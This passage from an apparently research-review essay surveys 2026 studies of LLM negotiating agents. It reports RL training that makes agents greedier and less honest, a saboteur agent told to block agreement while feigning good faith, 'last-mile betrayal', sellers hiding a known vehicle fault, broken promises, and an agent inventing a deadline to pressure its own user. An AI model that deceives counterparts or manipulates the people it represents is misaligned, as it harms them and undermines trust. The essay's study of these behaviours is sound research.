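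When neither agent knew the other's limit, however, the trained sellers lost so many deals that they earned less than before training, by 10 units with GRPO and 28 with CISPO. A developer that tests its agent only under its training conditions could easily miss this drop.

In another experiment, a single model learned both roles by bargaining with itself, and prices moved in the seller's favour in most conditions. With CISPO, when only the buyer knew both limits, the seller gained 15 units and the buyer lost 22, so total welfare fell from 90 units to 83. Total welfare fell most, by 14 units, when the trained model sold to an untrained buyer and neither knew the other's limit. The seller earned 13 units more and the buyer 27 less. When the trained model played both sides in this condition, the total fell by 8 units. The trained seller's honesty score also dropped in this condition, by 0.24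 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO.

The changes in price and payoff are calculated directly, but the changes in honesty depend on the judge's scores. In one negotiation over salt, an untrained seller wrote that it was happy to offer a fair price and asked for $5.50. The judge gave it a 2 for honesty. A jointly trained seller wrote nearly the same thing but asked for $7.00, above the buyer's ceiling of $6.17, and got a 0. Neither seller mentioned its floor in these messages. The judge therefore seems to have counted a greedy offer as a lie. Since training made agents greedier, some of the measured drop in honesty may come from their prices.

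One agent's behaviour may also affect the other's rating. When the researchers trained only the buyer with CISPO, the untrained seller's honesty score fell by about 0.1 in both conditions where the judge rated it. This is much less than the trained buyer's drop of 0.36, so training probably made the buyer less honest, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The paper also doesn't report comparing the judge's ratings with human ratings, and GPT-5.2 rated conversations between copies of itself.

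Other studies use stricter methods. *Trilemma* (2026), which examines whether agents keep their users' confidences, ran its judge three times on the same messages and accepted a label only if all three runs agreed. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) uses scripted opponents and checks an agent's duties to its user without a model as judge. A program can easily detect that a seller is lying if it claims a floor of $2.30 when its real floor is $1.32, but it would struggle with a hint that $1.50 barely covers the costs.

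### Binding offers and free messages

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* does not measure honesty, so it needs no judge. Its agents make binding offers with one software tool and send messages with another. A program can therefore calculate every payoff, and a price mentioned in a message never counts as an offer. Both agents can look up an item's past prices, so a buyer can check what a seller says about the market, but not what it says about the lowest price it would accept.

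Five models released in 2025 played 15,000 negotiations against each other. In a third of them, the seller's minimum price was above the buyer's maximum, so any deal would have left at least one agent worse off. Agents rarely accepted a loss in these negotiations, but some gave in to a strong opponent. When OpenAI's o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 sellers accepted a loss in 11.5% of these negotiations and Gemini-2.5-Flash sellers in 9.5%.

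The models reached 86% to 98% of worthwhile deals, depending on the model and its role. The paper mentions Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem but doesn't calculate how many deals are possible under it. Under the paper's rules for choosing price limits, perfectly strategic agents using the best voluntary protocol would close about 89% of worthwhile deals for a second-hand item listed at $200 and about 72% for a hair dryer that has sold for between $365 and $430. The models appear to have closed more deals than perfectly strategic agents could. The theorem covers only agents that lie whenever lying benefits them, which these models probably didn't do.

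The researchers also trained two small Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, first by having them imitate negotiations that a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had conducted with itself. This roughly doubled the share of the surplus that the models won in each deal. For example, the smaller model's share when buying from GPT-4.1 rose from 22% to 41%. But imitation made most of the agents choosier. When selling to GPT-4.1, the larger model closed 97% of worthwhile deals before this training and 49% after it.

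Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then undid both changes. The 14-billion-parameter seller closed 99% of worthwhile deals, but its share of the surplus returned to its original level of about 40%. In negotiations without a worthwhile deal, the 8-billion-parameter seller had accepted a loss from o3-mini only 0.25% of the time after imitation, but did so 6.5% of the time after reinforcement learning. The payoff part of the reward was zero whether an agent walked away or accepted a loss, so that part didn't discourage bad deals.

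Rewarding an agent for its payoff can therefore make it either too aggressive or too eager to agree. Miceli-Barone and colleagues counted losses as negative and trained against a weak opponent, and their agents demanded more and closed fewer deals. We can't tell from the bilateral-trade experiments whether the agents that became more eager to agree also became more honest.

### An agent that secretly wants no deal

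Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, told one of five negotiating parties to prevent any agreement while pretending to negotiate normally. The parties negotiate 20 projects in succession. For each project they must settle five issues, such as budget and location, with four options each, which makes 1,024 possible packages. Each party privately scores the options and has a minimum total that it will accept. Between seven and ten packages meet the minimums of all four honest parties. A package passes if four of the five parties accept it, and the talks over each project end after 15 rounds.

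The agents don't keep the transcripts from earlier projects. They carry over only a trust score between 0 and 1 for each of the other parties, which the researchers had them form in three ways. In one, an agent counts each party's good and bad acts, such as keeping or reversing a public endorsement, and a formula turns the counts into a score:

trust = (g + 1) / (g + b + 2),

where g and b are the good and bad acts so far, with older ones counting less. A party with no record starts at 0.5. In another version, the agent follows a rubric that includes how often a party cast the deciding vote against a package. In the remaining version, the agent chooses its own criteria.

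All three methods usually exposed the saboteur. By the fifth project, honest agents gave it their lowest trust score in at least 82.5% of assessments. Letting agents use their own criteria worked best with Gemini-2.5-Flash, where it identified the saboteur about 98% of the time, but worst with Grok-4.1-Fast. The formula was never the best method, but it identified the saboteur more than 89% of the time with both models.

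Knowing which party was the saboteur did not lead to many more agreements. In groups with two hard bargainers, Gemini agents agreed on 47% of projects and Grok agents on 41.5% without trust scores, and adding the scores made no significant difference. With explicit instructions on how to use the scores, Grok's rate rose to as much as 53.5% in these groups, and from 45.5% to as much as 68.5% in groups with only one hard bargainer. Gemini's rate rose significantly only in the groups with one hard bargainer.

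Sarker and colleagues tested whether the instructions helped only by improving the agents' trust scores. They gave agents with instructions the scores that Grok agents had formed without them. In the groups with one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points. The same instructions with constant or random scores produced no significant gain. The agents therefore needed both accurate scores and instructions on how to use them.

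The voting rule explains why so many projects failed. If the saboteur rejects every package, all four honest parties must accept the same one. In about 90% of the projects that failed in Gemini's groups with two hard bargainers and trust scores, an honest party had proposed a package that all four could accept, but one hard bargainer voted against it. In one case, a hard bargainer turned down a package worth 77 points to try for one worth 92. The hard bargainers had usually identified the saboteur, but they recognised that its rejection made their own vote decisive in only 0.8% of cases.

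Some models may not have this problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached agreement on 94.5% of projects without trust scores, so the researchers focused on models with more room to improve.

The saboteur also leaves evidence from the first project onwards. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a harder case called last-mile betrayal, in which an agent earns trust and then breaks it when the stakes are highest. If A had dealt honestly with B on 19 small plans, A would have an excellent trust score when the two negotiated the design of a successor.

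### What the lies are about

The lies that Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured were about the speaker's price limit, which is a preference. In the bilateral-trade experiments, any lie that would have helped an agent was also about its price limit, because the limits were the only secret. The saboteur also hides a preference, but the honest parties need to know it mainly to predict how the saboteur will vote.

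In all three studies, the responder can calculate what an offer is worth to it. The buyer knows its own ceiling, and each party can score every package. An agent with enough information can also challenge what the other side says. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reproduces a trade in which one GPT-5.1 agent disputes the other's claim about fairness.

Lies about the object are harder to catch. In the used-vehicle negotiations in *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), all the seller models withheld a transmission fault they knew about when it threatened their goal. B would face the same problem if A knew that a component of its design leaked customer data. A vehicle with a hidden fault is still much simpler than a joint plan, because the buyer knows what a working transmission should do.

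Some experiments let agents make promises before they act. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), each agent publicly announces what it will do in a one-shot game and then chooses privately. The paper finds that leading models readily break these promises when doing so benefits them. *When Agents Lie* (2026) studies promises in repeated games, where the other player can respond to a broken promise.

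A promise can also be false when nobody intends to break it. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that an agent has no means of keeping. For example, an agent with no memory between sessions can't keep a promise to check on a system next month. A lie detector might not flag that promise, but the agent's developer could prevent it by limiting what the agent may promise.

Agents sometimes deceive the people they represent too. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) reproduces a negotiation in which an agent invents a two-minute deadline to press its user into accepting a deal. If A's developer approved a joint plan under such pressure, B could receive a promise that A's developer had never properly considered.

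Searches of the 2026 literature found no experiment in which AI agents negotiate a complex joint plan that the responder cannot evaluate. *Trilemma* comes closest to a joint plan, since its agents must agree on which employees will work on two software tasks, but the plan is simple. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), a client agent chooses between two bidders using only what they say, so it can't check their promises, but it doesn't design anything with them. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) draws on research into credence goods, such as repairs and medical treatment, where a customer may never find out whether the service was necessary. B has a similar difficulty with a design it can't judge, but a customer buying a repair doesn't have to plan the work with the seller.

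Theorists have begun to study this kind of responder. In *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (2026), a proposer picks one policy from a set, and a responder who may be unable to evaluate it must accept it or keep the status quo. Suppose A can propose any of ten designs. Nine would each give B 20 units, and the tenth, which is best for A, would leave B 50 units worse off. A random design would be worth 13 units to B on average, but A will propose the tenth. If B can't tell the designs apart, it should refuse any proposal, including the nine designs that would benefit it.
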